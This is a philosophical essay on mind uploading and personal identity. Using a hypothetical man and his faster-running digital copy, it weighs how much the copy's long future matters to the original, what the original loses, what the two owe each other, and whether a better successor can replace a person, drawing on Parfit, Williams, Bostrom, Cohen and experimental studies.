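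Running the computer faster makes little difference to Dave's stake. Going from ten times human speed to a hundred times gives DigiDave another 3,600 years but adds less than half a unit, because almost all the years that count are already in the sum. Going from human speed to ten times human speed does help, because it fits more years into the period when DigiDave still resembles Dave. Whether the table shows a gain or a loss depends on how much DigiDave changes in each year he lives.

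This result depends heavily on letting the weight fall towards zero. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit treated continuity as a separate reason for special concern, alongside connectedness, and continuity does not fade. If continuity keeps the weight of any year from falling below 2%, DigiDave's fast-changing life counts for about 33 units, just ahead of the human life at 31, so the loss becomes a small gain. Speed also matters again. With *h* at 50, going from ten to a hundred times human speed raises Dave's stake from about 118 to about 226, because even 2% of thousands of good years is a lot.

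Dave needs to know whether a happy man, linked to him only by a long chain of memories and traits, gives him any self-interested reason at all. McMahan imagines that something will erase your whole psychology while your brain stays conscious, and that someone will then torture your body. It seems rational to fear the torture, though none of your memories or traits will remain. McMahan thinks the mere continuity of a conscious brain justifies much weaker concern for future benefits, if any, and especially for distant ones. That counts against the 2%, but McMahan is judging a case in which no chain of memories or traits links you to the later mind. Such a chain does link Dave to DigiDave, and it is hard to be sure that it is worth nothing.

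### A future worth wanting

A weighted sum treats welfare as something Dave wants in any form. Bernard Williams rejected this view of welfare in his 1973 essay on the Makropulos case. In the Karel Čapek play it discusses, Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir of life and has been 42 for 300 years. She has become bored and cold, and nothing matters to her any more. She refuses another dose and dies.

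Williams thought that I have reason to want a future only if it meets two conditions. It must clearly be me who lives it, and the life must be suitably related to the aims that now make me want to go on living. He called the desires behind such aims categorical. *Williams on immortality*, a set of Pomona College course notes, contrasts them with desires that can be satisfied just as well by getting rid of them. If you are hungry, a pill that removes your appetite deals with the desire as well as dinner would. But if you want your daughter to be happy, a pill that makes you stop caring won't give you what you want.

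Williams used these conditions to argue that nobody should want to live for ever. If your character stays the same, eventually everything that could interest a person like you will have happened, and you will end up like Elina. But if it changes enough to keep you interested, the life may no longer have much to do with the aims you wanted to live for.

At the end of his 400 years DigiDave would be 440, about a century older than Elina. He might not be bored, since people differ in how easily they tire of things, and some pleasures, such as music and friendship, can stay enjoyable however often one has had them. Williams's worry about change is harder to answer. Dave can't answer it by having engineers remove DigiDave's capacity for boredom, because that would change DigiDave's character further and do nothing for Dave's aims.

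Speed can also do harm that the table doesn't show. Suppose Dave's strongest reason for living is to see his eight-year-old daughter grow up. When she turns 18, ten calendar years from now, a DigiDave running at ten times human speed will have lived for a century. His bonds to Dave will have fallen to a quarter of their original strength if *h* is 50, and to about a thousandth if *h* is 10. Her eighteenth birthday may then matter little to him. If the computer ran at human speed, he would still be largely the father who wanted to be there.

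The philosopher Nicholas Agar has a different objection, which concerns how far a person moves beyond the human range. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he accepts moderate improvements to human abilities but opposes radical enhancement, which would raise them far above what is now possible for humans. He defends what he calls species-relativism, the view that one kind of being can rightly value experiences that would be worth little to another. So even if posthumans are right to love their lives, we may have no good reason to exchange ours for theirs.

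Imagine that Dave plays the piano, rather badly, with two friends on Thursdays. A mind that could hold a whole symphony at once might find those evenings unbearable, and might not be mistaken. On Agar's view, Dave wouldn't be mistaken either if he turned down such a mind so that he could keep enjoying those evenings. Agar also argues, separately, against uploading because nobody should bet their life on a computer's being conscious. That argument doesn't apply here, since we are assuming that DigiDave is conscious.

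Agar gives Dave a reason to question the figure of 1.5 units a year. If DigiDave's extra happiness comes from pleasures that mean nothing to Dave, perhaps Dave should not count it at full value. But if DigiDave changes slowly, with *h* at 50, Dave would still gain by uploading unless he thought a year of DigiDave's life was worth less than about 0.43 of a human year. He might think that if he loves his Thursdays enough. However, most of the early years, which count most, would contain much that he values now.

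In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) argues that some posthuman lives would be very worthwhile, and that it could be very good for human beings to become posthuman. He counts anyone with at least one posthuman capacity as posthuman, and focuses on the capacities to stay healthy, to think and to feel. By this definition, DigiDave could become posthuman without becoming a stranger to Dave. He would qualify by staying healthy for 400 years, even if he never became any cleverer and never missed a Thursday.

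Bostrom also regards a short life as a limit on character. He asks what Beethoven or Goethe might have become if they were still alive. They might have turned into rigid old men who talked only about their early achievements, but with health and youthful vigour they might have kept growing, as men and as artists, into a maturity nobody has yet reached. On this view, someone who refuses all deep change to protect his present self gives up the best of what that self could become.

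Williams would ask whether Beethoven at 40 had any reason to want it, which depends on what he cared about. If he wanted above all to write better music than he could yet imagine, a future in which he did so would be closely related to his aims, even if he would not have understood the music. Dave may have open-ended aims of this kind as well as his attachment to his daughter. If he wants to outgrow his present tastes, a future that departs from them can still give him something he wants.

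### The child who grows up

Bostrom's title suggests a simple objection to the idea that great change is a loss. An adult has forgotten nearly every day of being five, no longer cares about dinosaurs, and has ambitions the child could not have understood. Parents may be wistful about this, but hardly anyone thinks growing up is a tragedy for the child. If so much change does the child no harm, why should it harm Dave?

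The halving sum strengthens the objection. Suppose a five-year-old could either grow up or stay a contented five-year-old for the next 70 years. If growing up provides 1.5 units a year with an *h* of 10, and staying a child provides 1 unit a year with an *h* of 50, then growing up counts for about 21 units for the five-year-old and staying a child counts for about 45. Anyone who took the sum as a complete account of a person's interests would have to conclude that the child is better off never growing up.

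McMahan's account raises a related problem. It gives a fetus very little interest in its later life, so it is hard to explain why it would be wrong to injure a fetus in a way that would make that life worse. He used to answer that the injury frustrates the later person's interests, but he now thinks this answer often fails. If a woman has had a serious condition since birth, it will have helped to shape her work, her marriage, her children and her values. A life without it would have contained few of the people and projects she loves, so she may reasonably not regret having it. A similar answer also seems to fail for the child who never grows up, because a child who stays five would never acquire the adult interests that staying five would frustrate.

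One could avoid this problem by saying that everyone has an interest in having the best possible life as a whole, however weakly its parts are connected. On that view, growing up is clearly good for the child, and if Dave survives as DigiDave, all 600 units count for him however much he changes. McMahan rejects the view because it implies that the death of a newly formed fetus is the greatest loss anyone can suffer. Many people would agree with him and also think that a child should grow up. They need a theory that gives psychological ties less weight in the child's case than the halving sum does.

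Unlike Dave, a child has few settled aims, and many of those point forward, like the wish to be big. At 40, Dave has a marriage, a trade and convictions he has argued for. Williams's condition is much harder for a future to meet when the person looking forward has so much that it could fail to satisfy. *Stacking time relative interests (2019)*, a blog post about McMahan's theory, notes that even a newborn has some slight connection to its adult self. A five-year-old has more, and Dave has far more to lose than either. So the child's case shows that great change need not be a loss for someone whose character has barely formed, but it doesn't show the same for Dave. Yet an adult who loses his faith at 30, or recovers from a long addiction, may also share few aims with the person he was, and we often congratulate him on the change.

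A defender of Dave's present self might instead appeal to the rate of change, since children grow up over many years and have time to get used to each new stage. This argument is weak against the upload if we count the years as DigiDave lives them. With an *h* of 10, he changes no faster than I supposed the growing child did. His old friends would see ten years of change in one year, but he would live through all ten. Unlike a child, whose character becomes more stable in adulthood, DigiDave goes on changing at a childlike rate for four centuries.

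It would prove little if DigiDave were as glad that he changed as adults are that they grew up. People tend to be attached to the life they have, even when another would have been better, as McMahan's example of the woman with the condition shows. The child who stayed five might be glad of that too. It would be more reassuring if DigiDave approved of every change before he made it. Bostrom similarly thinks that becoming posthuman is most likely to be good for someone if the changes are gradual and freely chosen at each step, add capacities without removing old ones, preserve many memories and relationships, and fit the person's own story. These conditions are sensible, and a person who met them all would keep *h* high. But choice at each step is not enough by itself. DigiDave could agree to a thousand small changes and arrive at a life that Dave would have refused outright, and it is a further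 question whether Dave's or DigiDave's judgment of that life should prevail.

The appeal to a story may help Dave more. In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman denies that a good life is just a string of good years. He imagines a couple whose first ten years of marriage are troubled. They could divorce and each find happiness with someone else, or learn from their troubles and become happy together. Even if the later years were equally pleasant either way, many people would prefer to have saved the marriage, because then the bad years would not have been wasted.

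If Velleman is right, a much later event can matter to Dave even if DigiDave no longer remembers much about being him. Suppose Dave has worked on one mathematical problem since he was 20, and DigiDave solves it 200 years after the scan, using a method that Dave began. With *h* at 50, any pleasure DigiDave takes in the solution carries only a sixteenth of its original weight for Dave. The solution still makes sense of Dave's 20 years of work, and there is no obvious reason to discount that by the same factor. But the same would be true if one of Dave's students had completed the proof, so a shared story can give Dave a reason to care about someone's future without giving him the kind of stake he has in his own.

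### The Phineas Gage experiments

Unlike many other great changes, growing up is mostly a change for the better, which may be why it doesn't look like a loss. In 1848 an accident drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway worker. He survived, but according to the usual story, which historians dispute, he became so much crueller that people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers have used the story to suggest that a large enough change of character ends a person's existence.

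Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, tested whether the size of the change explains the reaction. He gave 140 people one of two versions of the story. In one, a kind Phineas becomes cruel after the accident, and in the other, a cruel Phineas becomes kind. Participants then read about two characters who disagreed. Art thought Phineas had changed but was still the same person, while Bart thought Phineas no longer existed and a different person had taken his place. Participants rated their agreement from 1 (strongly with Art) to 7 (strongly with Bart), and the average was 2.61 when Phineas improved and 3.26 when he got worse. The difference was modest but statistically significant, and in both versions participants leaned toward Art's view on average.

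Tobia found a similar pattern with a story of Parfit's, again with 140 people. In Parfit's version, a young Russian socialist makes his wife promise to give his land to the peasants even if he later changes his mind, which he does. Tobia also wrote a version in which the young man opposes socialism and later comes to favour it. People agreed more strongly that he was still the same man in the version where he became more generous, with averages of 2.85 and 3.63. Tobia's *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* reports the pattern again with John, a brain-surgery patient who wants to destroy research data about his earlier self. The averages were 2.77 for improvement and 3.80 for decline, though a single question covered both John's identity and his right to destroy the data.

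If these answers are about identity, people will readily accept a kinder DigiDave as Dave and hesitate over a crueller one. Their answer would be less clear if he became cleverer but colder. Tobia discusses *Flowers for Algernon*, a novel in which a man with an intellectual disability becomes brilliant after an operation. Some readers say the operation reveals who he really was. They tend to overlook that he also becomes more selfish, which they would count as a decline if they were judging by his character.

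Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues, in *One—But Not the Same*, doubted that the answers were about identity. They registered their predictions in advance and repeated the Gage experiment almost word for word with 301 people. The averages were nearly the same, at 2.65 for improvement and 3.32 for decline. They also asked how many people the story described, apart from Art, Bart and the doctors. About 93% answered "one" when Phineas improved, and 92% when he got worse. So most people who felt the cruel man was somehow not Phineas still believed only one man had been in the accident.

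This makes the experiments poor evidence that moral decline literally ends a person's life, but they may show something else about what people mean by "the same person". Knobe, in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, grants that the cruel man is obviously Phineas in one sense, and looks for another in which he isn't. That second sense may involve values, as when someone says that a man who runs experiments all day but doesn't care about the truth is not really a scientist. De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, resist the view that such judgements are only about similarity.

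The direction of change doesn't always have the same effect either. In their review *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I*, Everett, Skorburg and Livingston report that one team found moral improvement less disruptive than decline, while another found that the direction made no difference. In their own study, people thought a friend became more of a different person by getting morally worse than by getting better, but they thought the reverse about an enemy. People's answers may partly reflect what they value or expect in the person, since this pattern is hard to explain if they are only working out who has survived.

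Judgements about value may matter more to Dave than judgements about how many people there are, since he can agree that there is one man throughout and still wonder how much to care about him. Everett and colleagues describe experiments closer to this question, in which participants imagined that their partner and a stranger had exchanged brains, and had to choose which of the two resulting patients to save or look after. They felt less bound to the patient with their partner's brain if that patient had lost all moral conscience than if the patient had lost all memories. By that standard, Dave might have more reason to care about a DigiDave who had forgotten Dave's childhood but kept his conscience than about one who remembered everything but had stopped caring about anyone. But the participants were deciding what they owed to someone they loved, and people may judge their own futures differently.

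## What does the original lose when the copy moves ahead?

After a non-destructive scan, BioDave gets up from the table with the same body, the same job and about 40 years to live. He and his digital copy, DigiDave, both remember paying for the scan. BioDave has no reason to doubt that he survived, but he may well wonder whether he will lose anything if DigiDave lives for 400 years.

### Before and after the scan

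What Dave thinks on the morning before the scan carries over into both lives. If he decides at breakfast to learn Italian, BioDave and DigiDave will both remember the decision and can act on it. If BioDave decides that evening to learn Greek instead, DigiDave won't know unless someone tells him. It seems that BioDave can no longer look forward to both futures, as Dave could, but only to his own.

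If Dave's ties to each future halve every 50 years, his stake is about 31 units in BioDave's life and about 108 in DigiDave's. If he may count both, he has 139 units to look forward to at breakfast, but by the evening BioDave seems to have only 31. Yet neither life has become shorter or less happy. DigiDave has also lost his stake in BioDave's 40 years, but he has little reason to mind because he kept the larger share.

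If Olson is right that uploading only creates a new person, Dave never had a stake in DigiDave's life, and BioDave has lost only a mistaken hope. Parfit, by contrast, thinks that just after the split, the original's relation to his copy still contains almost everything that matters, so he doubts that the original's stake drops at that point.

### The Branch-Line Case

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines that he often travels to Mars by teletransportation. One day he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner sent his blueprint to Mars without destroying him, but damaged his heart, so he will die within a few days. He talks over an intercom to his replica, who has 40 years ahead of him. The replica promises to look after Parfit's wife and children and to finish his book. In the story, Parfit recently tried to comfort a dying friend with the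 same thoughts, and he now discovers how little they help.

Parfit argues that his prospects as the original are nevertheless about as good as ordinary survival. He had taken sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour but erased his memory of the second half. During that half-hour he was on a branch of his life that would soon end, because he would wake up remembering none of his thoughts from it. If he solved a problem, he had to write himself a letter about it, and he once found such a letter under his razor. Hardly anyone would regard falling asleep then as dying. Unlike the man who woke up, the replica is alive at the same time as the original, so Parfit adds an imaginary exam in which he divides his mind for ten minutes and neither stream of thought is aware of the other.

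Parfit advises the dying man to direct his concern back to the moment before he pressed the button, and then forward along the replica's life. He admits that this is difficult and that his view is hard to believe here. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) grants that most of us would think the man's prospect nearly as bad as ordinary death.

Both of his comparisons come from the life of one man with one brain. The man who took the pill wakes up, and the exam ends with a single candidate. Someone who thinks that the brain matters can accept both comparisons and still say that the man on Earth is about to lose everything. The comparisons may help a reader who already agrees that identity isn't what matters, because they show that a short branch, cut off from what comes next, needn't be terrible in itself. *Fission, sameness, and survival* raises another difficulty for *Reasons and Persons*. If Parfit's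 relation R also links people on different branches, then each of them survives as the other, and it becomes doubtful that R captures what we ordinarily mean by survival.

Parfit limits his claim to brief overlaps. If the replica had been created 40 years earlier and had lived his own life since, Parfit agrees that the dying man's relation to the replica would be better than ordinary death but "not nearly as good as ordinary survival". BioDave will be in a similar position when he dies at 80, but DigiDave will have lived apart from him for 400 years. If *h* is 50, DigiDave's ties to the Dave who lay down for the scan will have halved eight times.

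Even a brief overlap can also be long for a fast enough copy. At a thousand times human speed, the replica on Mars would live through more than eight years in the three days his original took to die. A copy that moves ahead deprives a dying original of some comfort, because he no longer leaves behind someone who will carry on much as he would have. BioDave could get that comfort back with a fresh scan at 79, though he wouldn't have had it at all if nobody had ever scanned him.

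### "Stuck in the meat"

For most of his life BioDave isn't dying, and he wants to know what a thriving copy is worth to him now. *Your transhuman copy is of questionable value to your meat self*, a post by Usul (2016) on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that it is worth next to nothing. The upload enjoys a digital world while you remain in your old brain. If you die after making a backup, you may feel cruelly tricked, because the immortality you were promised went to somebody else. At best the copy might be an ally who pursues your unselfish goals. He might also want your wife, resent the time she spends with you and feel entitled to your belongings, as you would in his place.

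Wiley would object that calling only the man in the old body "you" begs the question. Usul's answer is that he favours his current self, whichever one that is. He says that if he learned he was the copy and was going to live for ever, he would be delighted, and would care no more about the original than the original cared about him. His complaint is therefore only that BioDave enjoys none of DigiDave's life, however splendid it is.

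Some replies attack Usul's theory of the self. He identifies himself with a bare awareness that would still be his if he lost all his memories and character. One commenter asked why anyone should value an awareness that can't think, feel or remember. Another posed as a galactic overlord who destroys Usul's body every night and replaces it with a good copy. The overlord offered to stop for a month, after which Usul would die for good. Usul thought he would probably give up decades of apparently normal life for that month, because going to bed would horrify him.

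That theory is hard to accept, but BioDave can make the same complaint without it. Several commenters who think that memory and character make the person agreed that an original and a copy become separate people once their experiences diverge. One of them, who leaned towards this view, still expected that if he sat down on an upload couch, he would be the one to get up from it. Usul admitted that he might have written the post partly out of jealousy of people who hope for immortality outside the body, but he could still be right.

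The best reply in the thread compares the copy to family. The commenter on the couch favours uploading mainly because a copy would be much closer kin than any relative, and less because it offers a route to immortality. Another commenter would regard his copy as his most trusted ally. If they are right, BioDave can be glad of DigiDave's success as people are glad when a sister recovers or a son does well. Parents don't usually feel diminished when a child overtakes them. Usul, who never wanted children, concedes that a copy might be the tiniest of solaces, like a child or a respected body of work. BioDave has a daughter and may value that solace more.

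Brothers often do, though, and DigiDave is more like a brother than a son. He is the same age as BioDave when he wakes, and he wants the same house. The comparison with family gives BioDave a reason to care about DigiDave, but it doesn't show that BioDave will lose nothing to him.

### Worse off than what?

On the usual comparative account of harm, an event harms someone if it leaves him worse off than he would have been without it. To say that BioDave has lost something, we need to say what his life would otherwise have been like.

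If nobody had copied Dave, he would have had 40 units of welfare. BioDave also has 40, apart from the clinic's fee and any trouble that DigiDave causes him. Whether DigiDave enjoys 600 units or 6,000 doesn't affect this comparison.

BioDave may instead compare himself with the man who woke up digital. He is then 560 units short, and he probably feels that shortfall when the phone rings. But it is hard to say how he could have been that man, because no chance draw decided which of the two he would be. As Usul remarks, a non-destructive scan always leaves someone in the biological body.

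The nearest alternative is a scan that destroyed Dave's brain. On the biological view, BioDave would then be dead, so he is 40 units better off as things are. On the closest-continuer theory, Dave would have lived on as DigiDave with 600 units, so the technicians made him 560 units worse off by taking care not to kill him. Few people would sympathize with a patient who sued a clinic for this, and I take the result as evidence against the theory.

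BioDave might also compare his life with one in which he kept pace with DigiDave. If the clinic offered gradual uploading and he could have survived it, he might have had the 400 years himself. He would then be right that he missed 560 units, and if the clinic hid the option from him, he should be angry with the clinic. But he would have missed just as much if DigiDave's computer had failed on the first day, so his anger isn't about DigiDave's success. If gradual uploading doesn't exist, he is in the same position as everyone else who dies at 80.

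So only the comparison with a life in which nobody copied Dave shows how DigiDave affects BioDave. The other two comparisons may explain why BioDave feels poor.

### The possible losses

Suppose Dave paid for the scan because he expected to wake up in the computer. BioDave is crushed, like Graziano's customer, and for two years he enjoys life half as much as he otherwise would. He loses 1 unit, and this is a real loss because he would have been fine without the scan. He does not lose the centuries he had been counting on, because he would not have had them without the scan either, just as a man who misreads his lottery ticket does not lose the jackpot. Better advice before the scan would have spared him the misery.

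Envy could last longer. If BioDave loses a tenth of his welfare to it each year, he loses 4 units over 40 years. His envy may be unusually sharp, since people tend to envy those who started where they did, and DigiDave started as his copy. But BioDave's envy doesn't mean that DigiDave took anything from him, and most of the pain would stop if the two men lost touch.

BioDave may also lose an excuse. Most people can tell themselves that they would have been good pianists if they had had the time, and nobody can prove otherwise. But DigiDave has had the time, and if he plays beautifully, BioDave learns what he has missed. It is worse for BioDave if DigiDave is still bad after a century of practice, because he then learns that more time would not have made him good.

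With property and relationships, DigiDave can take something that BioDave would have kept. If they divide Dave's savings, BioDave has half of what he had before. Parfit describes an opponent who believes that after dividing he would be only one of the two resulting people. This man could rationally hope that his double soon dies, because the double would interfere with his relationship with the woman he loves. The hope is ugly, but the loss behind it passes the test. But that loss begins on the day the copy wakes, before he has outgrown anybody. DigiDave's growth might even reduce it, because by the first anniversary of the scan he has lived for ten years in another world and may no longer want the house.

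Growth makes the loss of roles and standing worse. An employer who can have Dave's skills at ten times the speed has little reason to keep BioDave. Only one of the two can be the first to find a proof, and it will usually be DigiDave because he is faster. Suppose that when BioDave is 60, DigiDave solves the mathematical problem Dave was working on before the scan. If BioDave would have found the proof himself at 65, he has lost the great achievement of his life. Otherwise he has lost only the hope of finding it, and he can finally read the answer.

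Finally, BioDave may feel obsolete. The nearest developed argument concerns gene-edited children, so it is only an analogy. In *Yesterday's Child*, Sparrow (2019) supposes that genetic enhancement improves quickly, so that children conceived in 2035 would have better genes than those conceived in 2030. Children could be enhanced only as embryos, so nobody could update the older ones later. Sparrow distinguishes this from growing old, which happens slowly and to everyone, and from having outdated skills. People can retrain, and skills affect only part of a life and seem less a part of who we are than our genes. He expects employers to prefer the newest cohort, and he cites evidence that people suffer more from being socially inferior than they gain from being superior. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, Sparrow (2015) calls the result an "enhanced rat race", in which each cohort risks losing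 to the next in the competition for important social goods.

BioDave can't easily update his brain, just as those children can't easily update their genes. If he goes back to the clinic, he may only get a second copy, whom he would also envy. But Sparrow also points out that once enhancement begins, people who were never enhanced become obsolete as well. By the same reasoning, if there are many digital people, BioDave will fall behind them whether or not one of them is his copy. DigiDave makes this worse mainly when he competes with BioDave at exactly the things BioDave is good at.

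Sparrow's deeper worry is that obsolescence properly happens to products, and that calling a person obsolete ranks human beings on one scale, as if they all existed for a single purpose. This gives BioDave a reason to reject the label. DigiDave is faster and may be better at mathematics, but that doesn't make BioDave an early model of a product. He could still lose his job if employers believed the label. Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, agrees that defenders of enhancement need to address the problem but notes, as Sparrow accepts, that it isn't a complete case against enhancement. Zuk, Kostick and Lázaro-Muñoz (2019), in *Could Genetic Enhancement Really Lead to Obsolescence?*, question whether enhancement would make people obsolete at all.

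### What the theories of welfare count

The size of these losses depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists count only pleasure and suffering. On this view, BioDave loses about 1 unit to disappointment and 4 to envy, which leaves him with about 35, plus whatever pleasure he gets from DigiDave's company. He would lose much less if he never learned that the copy had woken, so a hedonist clinic that cared only about BioDave might tell him that the scan had failed.

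Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well when he gets what he wants, whether or not he knows it. BioDave wanted to live for 400 years and won't, but he wouldn't have without the scan either, so the scan didn't cause that loss. He also wanted to be the first to prove his theorem. If he would otherwise have been first, DigiDave's proof is a loss to him on this view, even if he dies without hearing of it.

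The same theories may also imply that DigiDave benefits BioDave in some ways. Parfit distinguishes our direct concern about our own future, such as the dread of pain, from the concern we have because we want to finish our work or protect people we love. DigiDave can do a good deal to finish BioDave's work and protect the people he loves. If BioDave dies early, DigiDave will still remember his daughter's childhood and can help her. But if BioDave wants to outshine DigiDave, any success of DigiDave's frustrates that desire. Some desire theorists count only the desires a person would keep if he were calm and well informed, and BioDave might not keep this one.

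According to objective-list theories, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Knowledge, friendship and achievement are common examples. DigiDave's greater knowledge doesn't reduce what BioDave knows. By this standard, BioDave loses only when DigiDave takes something that just one of them can have, like the discovery of the proof or a place in someone's life. A list that included superiority over others would give a different result, but it would also imply that every gifted child makes their classmates worse off.

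None of these theories, then, makes the gap between 40 and 600 a loss to BioDave in itself.

### When the copy has less

In another sketch by Karnofsky, the copy is the one with the grievance. You are already a digital person with a report due at work, so you hire a company to make a temporary copy of you, and only half listen to the explanation. The next morning you wake alone in a hotel room. On a video call, another you explains that you are the copy. You will write half the report, have dinner with your favourite people at your favourite restaurant, and go to sleep. You won't wake up, but the other you will carry on with your life.

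The permanent version says this is like any other night's sleep, except that one day's memories will be missing. This is Parfit's sleeping pill case again, and the copy isn't convinced. He had wanted a copy to help with the report, but hadn't expected to be the copy. "I guess I just pictured myself as the permanent one," he says.

BioDave made the same mistake when he pictured himself as the digital one. Each man imagined only one outcome of the procedure and woke up as the other. Whoever gets the shorter or poorer branch can make this complaint, so it can't depend on bodies or originals having a special claim.

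The sketch is also a problem for the comparative account. We can compare BioDave's life with the one he would have had if nobody had copied Dave, because he would have existed anyway. But if the temporary copy is a new person, he wouldn't have existed unless someone had made him, so he hasn't missed a better life. Yet his grievance looks stronger than BioDave's, because he remembers a home and a family but has only one day, while BioDave still has his family and 40 years. The temporary copy's complaint is about how he is treated by the permanent version, who made him for a piece of work and now wants him gone. So what copies and originals owe each other can't depend entirely on whether one of them is worse off than he would have been.

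### What the two owe each other

Dave can best set fair terms before the scan, when he has reason to care about both men. In Karnofsky's sketch, the company would ideally require a consultation where customers think through what it would be like to wake up as the copy. The LessWrong commenter moridinamael wanted a firm policy in advance. If he woke up as a copy, he would obey the original, within reason, but would insist that someone end his life within a week, because he wouldn't want to live cut off from his friends and family.

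A policy of this kind may not bind the copy. In Parfit's 1987 response, the police catch his replica, whom he calls Backup, and a judge gives Backup a life sentence for a crime that Parfit committed before the scan. Backup protests that he can't deserve punishment for something done before he existed, and Parfit expects most of us to agree with him. DigiDave could make the same protest if BioDave held him to one of Dave's promises. But if DigiDave claims half of Dave's savings because he is continuing Dave's life, he should also accept half of Dave's debts and keep Dave's promises.

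A promise to die is different, and I doubt anyone should enforce it against a copy who has changed his mind. In the sketch, the company at least offers alternatives to a copy who refuses. He can retire to a community of digital people who run very slowly, or stay at normal speed as a kind of identical twin. If he stays at normal speed, neither version may ever make a temporary copy again.

Chalmers thinks it natural for BioDave to keep Dave's possessions, but he grants that DigiDave presumably has some rights. On Wiley's branching view, the two men would start with equal claims. Suppose Dave had £440,000, and that BioDave has 40 more years to pay for and DigiDave has 400. An equal division gives each man £220,000. Dividing the money in proportion to those years would give DigiDave £400,000 and BioDave £40,000, which seems absurd, because DigiDave can also work for most of his 400 years. BioDave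 has fewer years in which to earn and a body that will need looking after, so if the shares are unequal, there is a better case for giving him more.

BioDave might ask DigiDave to slow down. At human speed, DigiDave would have only 60 units by the time BioDave died, and BioDave couldn't reasonably ask him to give up the other 540 to spare BioDave 4 units of envy. If DigiDave can live the missing years later, he gives up much less, but he would still spend four decades living more slowly than everyone he knew in the digital world. BioDave could more fairly ask him to slow down for a phone call, or for their daughter's birthday.

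The case for sharing the gains is stronger. Dave's savings paid for the scan, so BioDave bore half the cost of a life that only DigiDave enjoys, and DigiDave should at least repay that half. He should also share the credit for the proof if he used a method that Dave began. Moving ahead also makes it easier for him to make up the 5 units of welfare that BioDave lost to disappointment and envy. That would take less than 1% of DigiDave's 600 units, if he could transfer welfare without losing much of it.

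Another commenter on Usul's post argues that the two men have a selfish reason to cooperate. If each expects the other to reason exactly as he does, neither can expect to cheat while the other plays fair. This is a good argument on the day of the scan, but a year later DigiDave will have had ten years to start reasoning differently, so BioDave would be wise to settle the terms on the first day.

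## Can a better successor replace the person it came from?

BioDave will die at 80 whatever terms he and DigiDave agree on. By then DigiDave may be wiser, kinder and funnier than BioDave ever was. Someone at the funeral might say that nothing has been lost, since everything good about Dave is still in the world and there is now more of it. Most people would be shocked, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with the claim. Someone could say the same if the scan destroyed Dave's brain, or if DigiDave changed so much that nothing remained of the man who first woke in the computer.

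### Cohen's conservatism

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. Suppose a sculptor can make a slightly better statue only by melting down a fine one. Someone who cared only about the total amount of beauty would melt it down. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes Cohen's objection that this would mistreat the old statue, as if it had mattered only as "a vessel of aesthetic value".

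Cohen describes two ways of valuing something that go beyond how much value it contains. If you care only about a violin's tone, you should swap it for one that sounds better. But you might value it as the particular fine violin it is, or because your grandmother played it to you. Bader (2013), reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, calls these particular value and personal value. A stranger needn't share your feelings about your grandmother's violin, but if it has particular value, even a stranger has some reason not to destroy it. Dave's wife likewise has her own reasons to want Dave and nobody else, while his particular value would give everyone a reason not to exchange him for a better man.

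The bias has limits. Bader expresses it as a rule that we should replace *x* with *y* only if

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*),

where *x* and *y* stand for the values of the two things, and Δ(*x*) is the extra weight that *x* gets because it exists. Suppose we put in the 40 units of welfare that Dave has left as a human and the 600 that DigiDave would have. Dave is then safe only if Δ is at least 560. If the computer ran at human speed, DigiDave would have 60 units, and a Δ of 20 would be enough. A man is worth more than the welfare he has left, so these figures are only an illustration, but they show that Cohen's argument is strongest against small improvements. He admitted that conservatism is "an expensive taste", because it means giving up value in order to keep the things that have it.

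Nebel agrees with Cohen that we shouldn't care about valuable things merely for the sake of their value, but he doubts that conservatism follows. Someone might lose a dress that belonged to Princess Diana while acquiring another of hers that is just as good. Even if they value both dresses for themselves and not for their use, it isn't obvious that they have more to regret than a person who has lost one ten-dollar bill and found another.

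Bader objects that the successor will exist too. Once DigiDave is awake, he has the same claim to extra weight that Dave had. So someone who follows Cohen should dread the exchange beforehand and be content with it afterwards, which is strange. Bader thinks Cohen went wrong by treating irreplaceability as an additional quantity of value. He suggests that a more promising view is that existing things have a status we must respect. This is easy to believe about people. It would be wrong to kill a man to make a happier one, and we don't need to work out how much extra value the first man had to know this. But Dave chose the scan himself, and respect for his status presumably includes some respect for his choices.

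Cohen's examples may also have a simpler explanation. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that someone who only wants the best outcome can explain many of them by counting a thing's history as part of its value. On the biological view of identity, Dave held his newborn daughter and DigiDave only remembers doing so, which gives Dave a kind of value that DigiDave lacks. But if history is one good quality among others, a successor with enough of the others could make up for lacking it.

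O'Brien, in *Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021), agrees that Cohen's own examples don't favour his view over ordinary theories of value, and offers a better example. He compares two universes without beginning or end. In one, a valuable thing has always existed and ceases to exist today. In the other, the same thing comes into existence today and lasts for ever. It exists for an endless time in both, so anyone who prefers the universe where it lasts seems to object to destruction itself. Quigley, in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024), accepts that some people will have this preference, but doubts it is strong enough to explain why nearly everyone shows some loyalty to what they already have.

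### Does the argument rule out growing up?

If valuable things have a claim to stay as they are, perhaps Dave's character at 40 has one. But then his daughter's character at eight would have one too, and her parents would have some reason to stop her growing up if they could.

Cohen makes an exception for things that change and disappear by nature, like bonfires and shooting stars. Children are like this too. Nebel doesn't think the exception fits Cohen's reasoning. If we let the tide take a sandcastle because a permanent one would be less charming, we seem to care more about the charm than the sandcastle. He also observes that nobody has a reason to keep a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one could replace it. So we can replace some existing goods without regret, and a stage of someone's life might be one of them.

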